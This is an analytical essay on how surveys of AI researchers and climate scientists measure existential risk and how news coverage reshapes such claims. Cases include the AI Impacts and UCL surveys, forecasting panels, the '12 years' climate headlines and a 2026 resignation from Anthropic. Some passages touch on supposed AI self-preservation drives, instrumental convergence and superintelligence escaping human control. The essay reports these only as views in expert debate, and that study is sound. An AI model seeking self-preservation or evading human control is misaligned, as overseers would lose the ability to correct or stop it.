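Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey questions and declined to answer them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he says many of the questions come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objects especially to the instruction to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher expects. He argues that almost any result from such questions could support an alarming conclusion.

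The table gives some evidence against the specific charge. Only the question about overall impact assumed that such machines would exist, and it produced the lowest mean. The three direct questions didn't assume this, so a researcher who thought the idea absurd could enter zero.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. This is a fair criticism of the science, but more detail would not necessarily have made the answers less alarming, since the version of the question that specified a cause, loss of control, produced higher estimates.

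Dietterich's broader point, that asking about extinction makes it seem a real possibility, is harder to answer. AI Impacts replies that half the participants considered everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction came up. It also says that people had often assumed nobody working in AI worried about existential risk, and that the researchers' answers disprove this. Grace told Scientific American that at least one survey should ask whether researchers see such a risk.

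The research's funding has also drawn suspicion. The money came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has supported effective altruism. AI Impacts says such funding is easy to find, so it has little incentive to please anyone. That addresses the concern about bribery, but the critics' more plausible worry is that the researchers and their funders already share an outlook, and that this shaped which questions seemed worth asking.

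### The one thing that worries researchers most

A team at University College London (UCL) avoided the problem by not mentioning extinction in its main question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). The team emailed researchers with AI papers on a preprint server in June and July 2024, and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The team then sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer.

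| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI, such as superintelligence | 2.0% |
| Unspecified safety fears | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal" technology and worry about how people will use it. They call the 3% figure a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative risks. The low figure is informative because respondents could have written anything. But even the most common category of worry made up only about a tenth of the answers.

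The figure also depends on how the coders defined their categories. "Existential risk" is separate from four neighbouring categories, shown in the last rows of the table, that could include similar fears. Together the five add up to 12%, or less if some answers belong to several of them. Many of those answers were not about extinction. The example that O'Donovan and colleagues give for alignment is about high-stakes decisions by systems that may not share our interests. Still, 3.4% is the narrowest count of researchers whose main worry is an AI beyond human control. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, the project's main coder, concedes that it "doesn't tell the full story". But the article's subtitle, "Our survey suggests not", goes further than the data do, because researchers can be concerned about the existential threat without it being their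 main worry.

### Why 3% and 5% can both be right

A researcher might think there is a 10% chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction and be almost certain that it will spread false information before the next election. If the misinformation worries her more because it is already happening, she belongs both to the 47% who gave AI Impacts a figure of at least 10% and to the 97% who did not tell the UCL team that existential risk was their main worry.

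Many researchers seem to think this way. AI Impacts asked a random half of its participants to rate how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for the spread of false information. About 38% of the same group should also have given at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, as in the whole sample. The two shares add up to about 124%, so at least about 24% must have held both views.

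Grace and colleagues point out that their question about concern can't show whether people find a scenario especially likely or especially disastrous. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* by asking 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters to rate the likelihood and the impact of 18 possible harms. Both groups thought existential risks, such as the collapse of civilization, were much less likely than economic or ethical harms but more damaging if they happened. Someone with those beliefs could reasonably name either kind of harm as the bigger worry.

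The voters rated the risks as both more likely and more severe than the experts did, and more of them wanted to slow AI down. More than half of each group wanted international bodies to manage the risks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 experts and only 120 (1.5%) agreed to take part, so the differences between experts and voters are less certain than their agreement about which risks are likely and which are severe.

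Neither of the larger surveys settles what governments should do. O'Donovan and colleagues recommend working on risks that already concern people "rather than speculating on future potential risks", but a list of people's chief worries leaves out their second worries. In the AI Impacts survey, 70% thought society should give AI safety research higher priority, but 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. Participants also considered the problem of machines that pursue the wrong goals important and difficult, but in general no more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

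### Was the response rate 4% or 7.6%?

O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as experts who can predict the future. They say this hides diversity and uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of framing risk. The last claim is mistaken, since AI Impacts also asked about misinformation, inequality, bias and jobs. The rest is partly right, because a headline median does hide diversity, but Grace and colleagues publish the full range of answers and stress how widely those answers differ.

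AI Impacts, in turn, criticises the UCL team's sampling. It says that the UCL survey had a response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for its own, and that the UCL team doesn't report efforts to measure or reduce bias in who replied. The UCL team puts its rate at 7.6% because it counts differently.

| | AI Impacts, 2023 | UCL, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations | 18,459, without those that bounced | 99,516 |
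| Began the survey | 2,778 (15%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Reached the end | 2,650 (14%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| In the final analysis | 2,778 (15%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

AI Impacts' 15% response rate includes everyone who answered at least one question, while the UCL survey's 4% includes only participants who finished, consented and entered the final analysis. Counted the same way, AI Impacts' rate was two to three times as high as UCL's, rather than nearly four times. AI Impacts paid participants and the UCL team did not, which probably explains some of the remaining difference.

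Even with the higher response rate, 85% of the invited researchers didn't take part. One reader of AI Impacts' summary objected that people who see little danger may never have opened the survey. Among participants, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more. If everyone who didn't reply would have put the risk below 5%, the share among all invited researchers would be only about 9%. That assumption is implausible, but it shows how much the result could depend on the people who didn't reply.

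AI Impacts has reasonable evidence that the bias is smaller. Few people dropped out after seeing the questions. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper and ignored her own invitation, suggested that busy senior researchers would be less likely to answer. Senior researchers did respond less often, but 59% of participants with more than 1,000 citations gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, about the same as in the whole sample. The figure was lower, at 48%, among those with 20 or more years in their field. These comparisons can't address Mitchell's other objection, that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

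The group's best evidence is that participants who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. These participants are unlikely to have joined the survey out of alarm about the subject. But the result also lends some support to Dietterich, because if the median is the same however much people have thought about the subject, the question itself may have partly influenced their answers.

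Open self-selection can have a far larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event, which used a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' basic question. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of existential risk, and AI had also advanced considerably in the two years between the surveys.

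### Why do experts disagree?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or professional experience in machine learning. Their beliefs formed two clusters. One group sees AI as a controllable tool and tends to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other group sees AI as an uncontrollable agent and expects sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

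The people least worried about catastrophe were also the least familiar with research on AI safety. For example, 63% of participants had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the name for Bostrom's claim that machines with almost any aim would take the same intermediate steps. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which can't be right if the 63% is.)

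Field suggests that explaining such concepts would improve the debate. That assumes unfamiliarity causes the lack of concern, but people who find the danger far-fetched may be unfamiliar with the concepts because they see little reason to read about them. The sample also included safety researchers from a fellowship that Field belonged to, who were bound to know the terms and likely to be worried. Those researchers knew somewhat less than the others about standard machine learning methods.

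The two clusters overlapped. Of the respondents, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. They presumably think the danger is real but smaller than the people warning loudest about it claim, a position that a single p(doom) doesn't convey well.

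Forecasting panels try to learn more by requiring people to explain their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 contest that rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Its 169 participants included specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

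The superforecasters' past accuracy gives little reason to prefer their lower number. When the institute checked 38 short-term questions settled by mid-2025, the two groups had done about equally well overall. Success with questions about the next three years also doesn't show that anyone can estimate the chance of an unprecedented event over eighty years. The specialists' figure could have been affected by who took part. About 42% of the tournament's specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

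In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 sceptical and concerned participants examine their disagreement together. In this project, "existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse that would leave humanity poor or very few in number for at least a million years. The concerned group put the chance of one by 2100 at 20%. To check whether this unusual definition was causing the dispute, the institute also asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, so the definition alone doesn't explain their disagreement.

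### How many deaths make a catastrophe?

For milder outcomes, the definition makes an enormous difference, and some surveys of AI experts set the threshold for a catastrophe very low.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes. The project used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and see a summary of one another's views between rounds. According to *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary of the same study, the 272 experts were judging a period of only five years. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". These outcomes can be far less severe than extinction, so the estimates are not necessarily more alarming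 than a 5% chance of extinction at some unspecified time. A financial crash could meet the second condition without killing anyone, and a million deaths is one two-thousandth of the two billion that Kemp and colleagues would require for a global catastrophe.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* shows the effect within a single panel. In May and June 2026, the institute asked AI experts about two outcomes of very different severity. It also asked them to imagine either slow progress, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, or rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks by then.

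| Outcome caused by AI | Deadline | Median expert's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years, after slow progress | 2050 | 1% |
| The same, after rapid progress | 2050 | 5% |
| The same, after slow progress | 2100 | 2% |
| The same, after rapid progress | 2100 | 10% |

A headline could truthfully report either that experts expect major harm from AI by 2050 or that they consider a global disaster by then unlikely. Kemp and colleagues classify even the more severe outcome, the death of a tenth of humanity, as a decimation rather than a catastrophe.

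The experts' written reasons are probably more useful than the exact percentages. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would frighten governments into imposing protections before hundreds of millions could die. That depends at least as much on politics as on computing, and machine learning researchers have no special expertise in politics.

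The experts also estimated AI's share of the risk of catastrophes on this scale from any cause. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk this century to AI if it progresses rapidly, and roughly 30% if it progresses slowly. Those who gave high shares thought AI would be involved in almost every route to disaster, while those who gave lower shares considered the other dangers substantial in their own right. This is the same disagreement over direct and indirect risk. One expert might count a pandemic that someone designs with AI's help as an AI catastrophe, while another might count it as a biological one.

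Careful forecasters also make mistakes with wording. In *Introducing LEAP*, an announcement of the same panel, the Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its account of an earlier result because the question had asked participants to predict other people's judgements rather than the probability of the event itself.

### What climate scientists have told pollsters

Surveys of climate scientists have mostly covered other questions. The oldest is whether human activity is warming the planet. In a 2021 study of 2,780 earth scientists, Krista Myers and colleagues found that 91% agreed it was, as did 100% of the climate experts who had published most.

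In 2021 journalists at the journal Nature surveyed 233 IPCC authors, and 92 replied. About six in ten expected at least 3 °C of warming by 2100, 88% considered climate change a crisis, and 82% thought they would see catastrophic impacts in their lifetimes. In 2024 the Guardian surveyed 843 senior IPCC authors and editors, and 380 replied. Of these, 77% expected at least 2.5 °C of warming, while only 6% thought warming would be kept to 1.5 °C. The response rates, 39% and 45%, were much higher than those of the AI surveys, although especially worried scientists may still have been more willing to reply.

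Neither Nature nor the Guardian asked for the probability that civilization would collapse or humanity would die out, and that probability can't be worked out from their results. Two scientists who both expect 3 °C of warming would give the Guardian the same answer even if one put the chance of the "broken world" that Steel and colleagues describe at 30% and the other put it at 1%.

Nature's 82% is a share of respondents, while AI Impacts' 5% is the median probability that respondents gave, so the two figures don't show that climate scientists are more pessimistic than AI researchers. If every climate scientist thought extinction had a 1% chance, 100% of them would believe there was some risk, but the median probability would be 1%. "Catastrophic impacts" also describes something much less severe than extinction. A scientist might reasonably use the phrase for a heatwave that killed 50,000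 people.

Comparisons of the two dangers therefore often rely on different kinds of source. For AI, a writer can quote the median answer from thousands of researchers. For climate change, the figures usually come from Ord, Halstead or 80,000 Hours, who are not climate scientists and reached their estimates by argument. Someone who sets a 5% risk from AI beside Halstead's 1 in 100,000 for the climate is comparing a quick answer to a questionnaire with the result of a long report. Questionnaire answers would tend to be higher even if the dangers were equal, since few people asked for a percentage enter one as small as 0.001%. Ord's estimates for AI and climate change at least come from the same person using the same definition.

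The surveys asked climate scientists and AI researchers different things, so the missing number can also mislead in the opposite direction. A reader might assume that climate scientists have considered extinction and rejected it, or that AI researchers are unusually gloomy. Pollsters could ask climate scientists AI Impacts' basic question, with "climate change" in place of AI, and give half of each group a list of rare events first. The answers would show how much of the gap comes from the questions. They would be little evidence of the true danger, because climate scientists know no more about the collapse of states than AI researchers do.

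## How did news coverage change the claims?

Few people read an IPCC report or a survey of AI researchers. They usually see the findings in a headline or a post, after an editor, campaigner or politician has shortened them. The same few changes recur, and they often leave the number unchanged but alter what it measures. Writers drop the condition on which a forecast depends, or quote the most alarming end of a range as if it were the whole range. Sometimes they turn a target that governments chose into a deadline for survival.

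### From a temperature target to "12 years left"

In October 2018 the IPCC published a special report on 1.5 °C of warming. *We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN* (Watts, 2018) covered it for the Guardian. The article's first sentence was more careful than its headline. In it, Watts reported that the world had a dozen years to keep warming to 1.5 °C, and that even half a degree beyond that would significantly worsen the risk of drought, floods, extreme heat and poverty for hundreds of millions of people.

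The year 2030 comes from two separate findings. The IPCC projected that, at the current rate, warming was likely to reach 1.5 °C between 2030 and 2052, which is 12 to 34 years after 2018. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces the slogan to the near end of this range. The IPCC also examined scenarios with a one-in-two to two-in-three chance of keeping warming below 1.5 °C. In these, emissions fall to about half their present level by 2030.

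Politicians and headline writers combined the two. In early 2019, Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said young Americans thought "the world is going to end in 12 years" if nobody dealt with climate change. The communication scholar Matthew Nisbet quotes her in *The Trouble With Climate Emergency Journalism*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He also quotes a New York magazine headline that attributed the statement "climate genocide is coming" to the UN.

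| Version | What 2030 marks |
|---|---|
| IPCC projection | The earliest likely date for 1.5 °C of warming, with 2052 as the latest |
| IPCC scenarios | Emissions at about half their present level, on a path that may keep warming below 1.5 °C |
| Guardian headline | The end of the time for limiting a catastrophe |
| Ocasio-Cortez | The end of the world, if people do nothing |

Myles Allen, the lead author responsible for this part of the IPCC report, explained the projection in *Why protesters should be wary of ‘12 years to climate breakdown’ rhetoric* (2019). His best estimate was that the planet had warmed by about 1 °C and was warming by slightly more than 0.2 °C per decade, which would take it to 1.5 °C around 2040. But it might already have warmed by 1.2 °C and be warming by 0.25 °C per decade, in which case the remaining 0.3 °C would take 12 years. So 2030 was a possible date for reaching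 1.5 °C, though not the most likely one.

Allen was more troubled by what people thought would happen on that date. He wrote that another quarter of a degree of warming would not "feel like Armageddon" to most of the teenagers then on strike from school. UCLA's *Daniel Swain in InsideClimate News* quotes an interview in which Swain made a similar point. He said no scientist claims there is a "magical threshold" between a habitable climate and an uninhabitable one. Swain still found 2030 a useful target because the next decade's decisions would matter so much.

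The slogan "12 years to act" can also make the problem sound less urgent than it is. Allen objected to it because the IPCC's scenarios require cuts to begin immediately, and even then may not succeed. He preferred to think of delay as a debt. The world emits about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and at £200 a tonne, removing one year's emissions from the air would cost £8 trillion. On this view, missing the 2030 target increases the debt, but cutting emissions in 2031 is still worthwhile.

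Asayama and colleagues describe how the deadline developed. In 1992 governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, and over the following decades they defined danger as 2 °C of warming, then 1.5 °C. Scientists found that peak warming rises almost in proportion to total carbon dioxide emissions, so they could convert a temperature limit into a budget of allowable emissions. Dividing the remaining budget by current annual emissions gives a number of years. Each step is reasonable, and most people understand years more easily than gigatonnes. But people no longer see the original judgement about what counts as dangerous, and the final figure looks like a fact of nature.

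Governments could extend a deadline of this kind by letting warming exceed 1.5 °C for a while, or by using solar geoengineering, which would reflect sunlight to cool the planet without reducing emissions. Headline writers brought the deadline forward. *The climate emergency* (Hayes, 2021) quotes a headline that read "12 years to save the planet? Make that 18 months", and describes a countdown clock with just under seven years left, which would reach zero at about the start of 2028. Asayama and colleagues thought the IPCC should have challenged the deadline openly, and complained that the panel and most climate scientists had kept silent. Allen had spoken up by then, but he was not speaking for the panel.

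### How civilization came to end in 2050

In May 2019 Breakthrough, a small think tank in Melbourne, published *Existential climate-related security risk* (Spratt and Dunlop, 2019), a policy paper with a foreword by a former chief of the Australian Defence Force. The paper describes a scenario in which governments do too little in the 2020s and emissions peak in 2030. Warming reaches 2.4 °C by 2050, and feedbacks that models underestimate add another 0.6 °C. More than a billion people leave the tropics, crop yields fall by a fifth and nuclear war becomes possible. Spratt and Dunlop then write, without giving a date, that "in high-end scenarios" the destruction is beyond anyone's capacity to model, "with a high likelihood of human civilisation coming to an end".

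The journalist Nafeez Ahmed broke the story for Vice in early June. The headline first had civilization ending "in 2050", but Vice later changed this to "starting in 2050", according to the Australian news site Crikey. In *A global story on the risk of civilizational collapse after 2050* (2019), Ahmed writes that he pushed for the change. By then other outlets had published their own versions, including the science site IFLScience and the music radio station ALT 98.7, which posted *A New Report Says Human Civilization Likely to End in 2050* (2019).

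| Version | Condition attached to the end of civilization | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Spratt and Dunlop | "High-end scenarios" | None |
| Vice, first headline | None | In 2050 |
| Vice, edited headline | None | Starting in 2050 |
| IFLScience headline | None | Within 30 years |
| ALT 98.7 headline | None | In 2050 |

Dropping the condition can greatly change a probability. Spratt and Dunlop mention a 5% chance that warming could exceed 3.5 to 4 °C by 2050. If this is what they mean by "high-end", and "high likelihood" means 80%, the chance of civilization ending this way is 80% of 5%, or 4%. That is "extremely unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, but the headlines called it likely.

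Six scientists reviewed the IFLScience article in Science Feedback's *Claim that human civilization could end in 30 years is speculative*. Amber Kerr, an agricultural researcher, called the headline "an outright misrepresentation" because it removed the condition. Richard Betts of the Met Office noted that even in the scenario, the collapse only begins around 2050 and takes a long time. Willem Huiskamp of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research asked how anyone could assign a high likelihood to something they said was impossible to model. He traced the claim to a Global Challenges Foundation report, which also offered no peer-reviewed evidence for it.

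Some of the exaggeration was in Spratt and Dunlop's paper itself. They wrote that 55% of the world's people would face more than 20 days a year of heat "beyond the threshold of human survivability". Two of the reviewers pointed out that the study behind this figure counted heat as deadly if at least one person in the region died, which is very different from heat that nobody can survive.

The reviewers were also a little generous about the paper's caveats. Kerr wrote that the paper gave a high likelihood of collapse only in the most unlikely scenario. But Spratt and Dunlop call their 2050 scenario "far from an extreme scenario" and later refer to "such a probable but catastrophic future". A reporter who read those lines could reasonably have concluded that they expected something like that scenario, and could easily have dropped a condition that the paper itself applied inconsistently.

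Ahmed defends his story by saying that the high likelihood applied only if fossil fuel emissions kept escalating, and that the critics missed this. But in the paper's scenario, emissions fall after 2030. His better argument is that climate models don't cover societal collapse, so climate scientists have no special authority on it. Steel and colleagues later made the same criticism of the research, but it doesn't support the claim of "high likelihood".

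Ahmed says the story had about 2.5 million reads at Vice. Hundreds of outlets covered it, many of them copying CNN. He guesses that between ten million and a hundred million people saw some version, and it is safe to assume that very few of them saw the scientists' corrections.

### What larger samples show

Cases like these are memorable partly because they are bad, so they can't show how common such changes are. In *Framing the climate crisis*, Merry and Mattingly (2024) looked for a trend by using automated text analysis to measure dread and fatalism in news stories and environmental groups' statements about the IPCC reports published from 2013 to 2022. The consequences the UN described became more dire over that time, but the tone and content of the coverage changed little. Merry and Mattingly interpret this as a political system under-reacting to new information.

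The finding is evidence against the idea that climate journalism as a whole became more doom-laden after 2018. It can't show that the coverage was accurate, because a study of change doesn't establish whether the tone was too alarming or too calm to begin with.

Other research suggests that the tone of news coverage depends heavily on where people read it. Carbon Brief's *Media response to 2022 IPCC report suggests shift to solutions-based reporting* describes a study of coverage of the panel's April 2022 report. News stories emphasised solutions and were at times optimistic, while popular social media posts were more likely to express hopelessness. The report was about how to cut emissions, which would favour stories about solutions, but people on social media were responding to the same report.

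Nisbet takes a harsher view of newspapers. In Issues in Science and Technology, he reviews earlier studies and concludes that journalists often gloss over caveats, emphasise the worst scenarios and leave out the IPCC's calibrated language. He also blames scientists. In 2015 the climatologist James Hansen and 16 co-authors worked with a public relations firm to promote a paper on melting ice sheets before other experts had reviewed it. The press material described a dramatic rise in sea level as "likely to occur this century", which went beyond the paper. Science reporters at the New York Times, the Associated Press, the BBC and the Guardian decided it was too early to cover the paper.

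Commercial incentives probably matter as well. The Center for Media at Risk (2026) advises journalists that crisis framing is associated with short-term clicks and sharing, and stories about opportunities with better memory and learning. The first-day figures an editor sees measure clicks but not what readers remember. The Center's advice draws partly on 25,000 social media posts from 13 major news outlets between 2010 and 2024.

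Some newsrooms chose stronger words as a matter of policy. In May 2019 the Guardian told its staff to prefer "climate emergency, crisis or breakdown" to "climate change", and "global heating" to "global warming". The editor-in-chief, Katharine Viner, said she wanted to be "scientifically precise" and thought "climate change" sounded too gentle for the "catastrophe for humanity" that scientists were describing.

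The new terms are more urgent but hardly more precise. "Emergency" conveys how soon people should act, and "breakdown" could mean anything from an unstable jet stream to the end of organised society. Neither indicates a severity tier. Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, reported at the time that Guardian writers could still use the original terms. Nisbet omitted this qualification in an essay that criticises journalists for dropping qualifications, and wrote that the newspaper would use the new terms "exclusively".

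### AI coverage since 2023

News about AI became somewhat more focused on danger after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares coverage before and after the release using "frames", which are types of situation that particular words bring to mind. Frames related to danger rose by about a quarter, from 1.76% to 2.19% of the total. Words such as "safe" can also trigger these frames, so a sentence reassuring readers about AI could add to the count.

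The same study found that journalists more often mentioned "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without explaining them. This may matter more than the percentages, because a reader who sees only "AI risks" can't tell whether the writer means a biased hiring program or human extinction, and will probably assume whichever is more familiar.

Extinction was a fairly small part of the coverage overall. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They had a language model summarise every negative impact that the articles mentioned, which produced 47,731 impacts from 16,312 articles. The researchers sorted these into six categories, listed here from the most to the least common:

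1. Societal risks
2. Legal and rights-related risks
3. Content safety risks
4. Cognitive risks
5. Existential risks
6. Environmental risks

The period includes the pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023, so the ranking is hard to reconcile with the complaint that talk of extinction had displaced coverage of present harms. But the method gives a passing mention in the last paragraph as much weight as a front-page headline, and the researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, mainly because of paywalls and missing pages.

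Freethink's opinion piece *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites a British study that found AI headlines from early 2023 were often sensational and tended to focus on warnings. Someone who only skimmed headlines that spring could have come away much more frightened than someone who read the full articles.

A news outlet's politics affects which AI dangers its readers hear about. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham and the same co-authors analysed 31,252 articles from six countries. Right-leaning American outlets wrote most about malicious people misusing AI, while left-leaning ones wrote most about economic, social and environmental harm. Readers of both kinds of outlet could therefore agree that AI is dangerous while having different dangers in mind.

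News coverage can also change a claim without misquoting anyone, which is harder to count. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a study by Manchester and Groningen academics of AI coverage in the New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. The study found more tension and uncertainty than simple hype, and a recurring theme of "open-ended technological inevitability". Most warnings about superintelligence apply only if somebody builds it. If readers come to think its arrival is inevitable, they will no longer see those warnings as conditional.

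### Bill Gates and "humanity's demise"

In most of the examples so far, news coverage made a claim sound more severe. In October 2025, Bill Gates made a less severe claim about climate change, and some people thought he was denying that it was a problem at all.

On 28 October, two weeks before the UN climate summit in Brazil, Gates published a memo criticising what he called a "doomsday view of climate change". Smith (2025), in *Bill Gates says a ‘doomsday’ outlook on climate is driving people to...*, quotes the memo's central sentence, in which Gates wrote that climate change "will have serious consequences", particularly for people in the poorest countries, but "will not lead to humanity's demise". Gates expected 2 to 3 °C of warming by 2100 and called climate change a very important problem that "needs to be solved". He wanted governments to judge climate spending by how much it improved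 lives, and to give more weight to health and farming in poor countries.

The next day Trump wrote on Truth Social that he had won "the War on the Climate Change Hoax" and that Gates had admitted to being wrong. Gates had made no such admission. He had said that climate change would not end humanity, and Trump treated this as a statement that climate change was not real. Trump would later similarly treat the retirement of RCP8.5 as proof that the UN's projections had been wrong.

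Many climate scientists were angry with Gates as well. Bravender (2025), in *Scientists fume over Bill Gates climate memo*, reported on 5 November that they feared the memo would send the wrong message just before the negotiations. Some called it a straw man because hardly any climate scientist had predicted the end of humanity. Gates protested that people had misread him.

The charge that Gates attacked a straw man is fair when applied to scientists, since few researchers held the doomsday view. Schlosser and Swain, for example, had rejected the idea of human extinction years earlier. But Gates was writing about a public debate that also included Extinction Rebellion, and the foreword to the Breakthrough paper had warned of a "real possibility" that human life was on the way to extinction.

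Besides denying that climate change would cause human extinction, Gates wrote in his memo that people would be able to "live and thrive" across most of the planet for the foreseeable future. That is hard to reconcile with the "broken world" that Steel and colleagues describe. Scientists had most reason to dispute this claim and his suggestion that money for climate projects might save more lives elsewhere, but the argument over "demise" drew attention away from both.

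Smith and Bravender both quoted the half of the sentence about serious consequences along with the half about humanity's demise, so their reporting did not cause this misreading. Trump's post left out the qualification. Gates had predicted something like it, writing that some climate advocates would see the memo as "a sneaky way" of arguing against taking climate change seriously. He seems not to have expected an opponent of climate policy to read it that way and thank him for it.

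### September 2026

In the second week of September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he had worked on training new models. He had previously worked at OpenAI. In a post on X, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). The post drew more than 110 million views, which can include repeat views by the same person.

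Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then publicly backed Coxon. According to Axios, he put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade was "not unreasonable".

On Thursday 10 September, reporters asked Trump whether he had concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said, but he offered no argument that extinction was unlikely. He worried instead that the United States would be in "a very bad position" if it failed to win the race with China. In the terms of securitization theory, he had changed the referent object, meaning the thing under threat, from humanity to the nation.

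The most alarming words were the researchers' own this time, so journalists had little need to exaggerate. Axios kept several of Hubinger's qualifications, including that the 10% figure was his own view and covered a decade. It also explained that people inside a laboratory can use such an estimate to express "enormous uncertainty" about a technology without precedent.

Readers could more easily miss differences in the forecasts' dates and severity. Coxon's "by the end of the decade" would normally mean by about 2030, while Hubinger's ten-year period ends in 2036. Anyone who combined Coxon's date with Hubinger's number would conclude that there was a 10% chance of extinction within about four years, which neither man had claimed. Axios listed Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of extinction alongside a 25% chance, from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that things go "really,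 really badly". Amodei's phrase could mean extinction, but it could also mean a dictatorship or a terrible war.

Coxon was also describing what AI developers in general believe. Hubinger confirmed that he believes it and, by writing "we", that at least some of his colleagues do too. AI researchers were less pessimistic when AI Impacts surveyed them in 2023. Their median estimate was 5%, and the basic question had no ten-year limit. They may have become more worried since, but a post by two people at one company can't show that.

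Of Hubinger's qualifications, news coverage was worst at conveying his view that current AI models are low-risk. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reported this view, but Axios left it out. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years would be about 1% a year, starting immediately. Hubinger evidently thinks most of the danger comes from later, more capable systems, so it depends mostly on what companies decide to build next.

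Axios came close to this point when it asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. A passenger who listened carefully would stay on the plane and object to the next generation, but many would hear only "one in ten" and want to get off.

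## Do stronger warnings move people, and do they cost trust?

A person who hears that AI has a one-in-ten chance of ending humanity might worry more, do something about it, or stop listening to whoever said so. Concern, action and trust can change separately, and a message that raises one can lower another, but people arguing over strong language often ask only whether it "works".

### Does a stronger word raise concern?

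In *Upping the ante?*, Feldman and Hart (2021) tested whether "climate crisis" and "climate emergency" affect readers differently from "climate change", two years after the Guardian told its staff to prefer the stronger terms. They showed 2,333 people invented news tweets that used one of the three terms and dealt with the damage from warming, responses to it, or both. The choice of term had no effect on participants' emotions, their support for climate policy or their belief that action could help. If the groups were equal, about 780 people saw each term, which is enough to detect a difference of roughly 0.15 standard deviations most of the time. A large effect is unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a very small one.

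The subject of the tweets mattered more than the term they used. According to the New Statesman (2021), tweets about damage made people more afraid and less confident that they could make a difference than tweets about action did.

Grist suggests two reasons why the terms made so little difference: the tweets were short, and readers may have stopped noticing the words, since one report found that "climate emergency" had become 76 times more common between 2018 and 2021. Earlier experiments had suggested that "crisis" might backfire. In 2013, college students who read a passage about the "climate crisis" reported less concern than students who read about "climate disruption" or other terms. *Comparing the effects of climate change labelling*, a 2020 experiment in Taiwan, found that "crisis" backfired among people with a conservative outlook. Feldman and Hart found neither effect.

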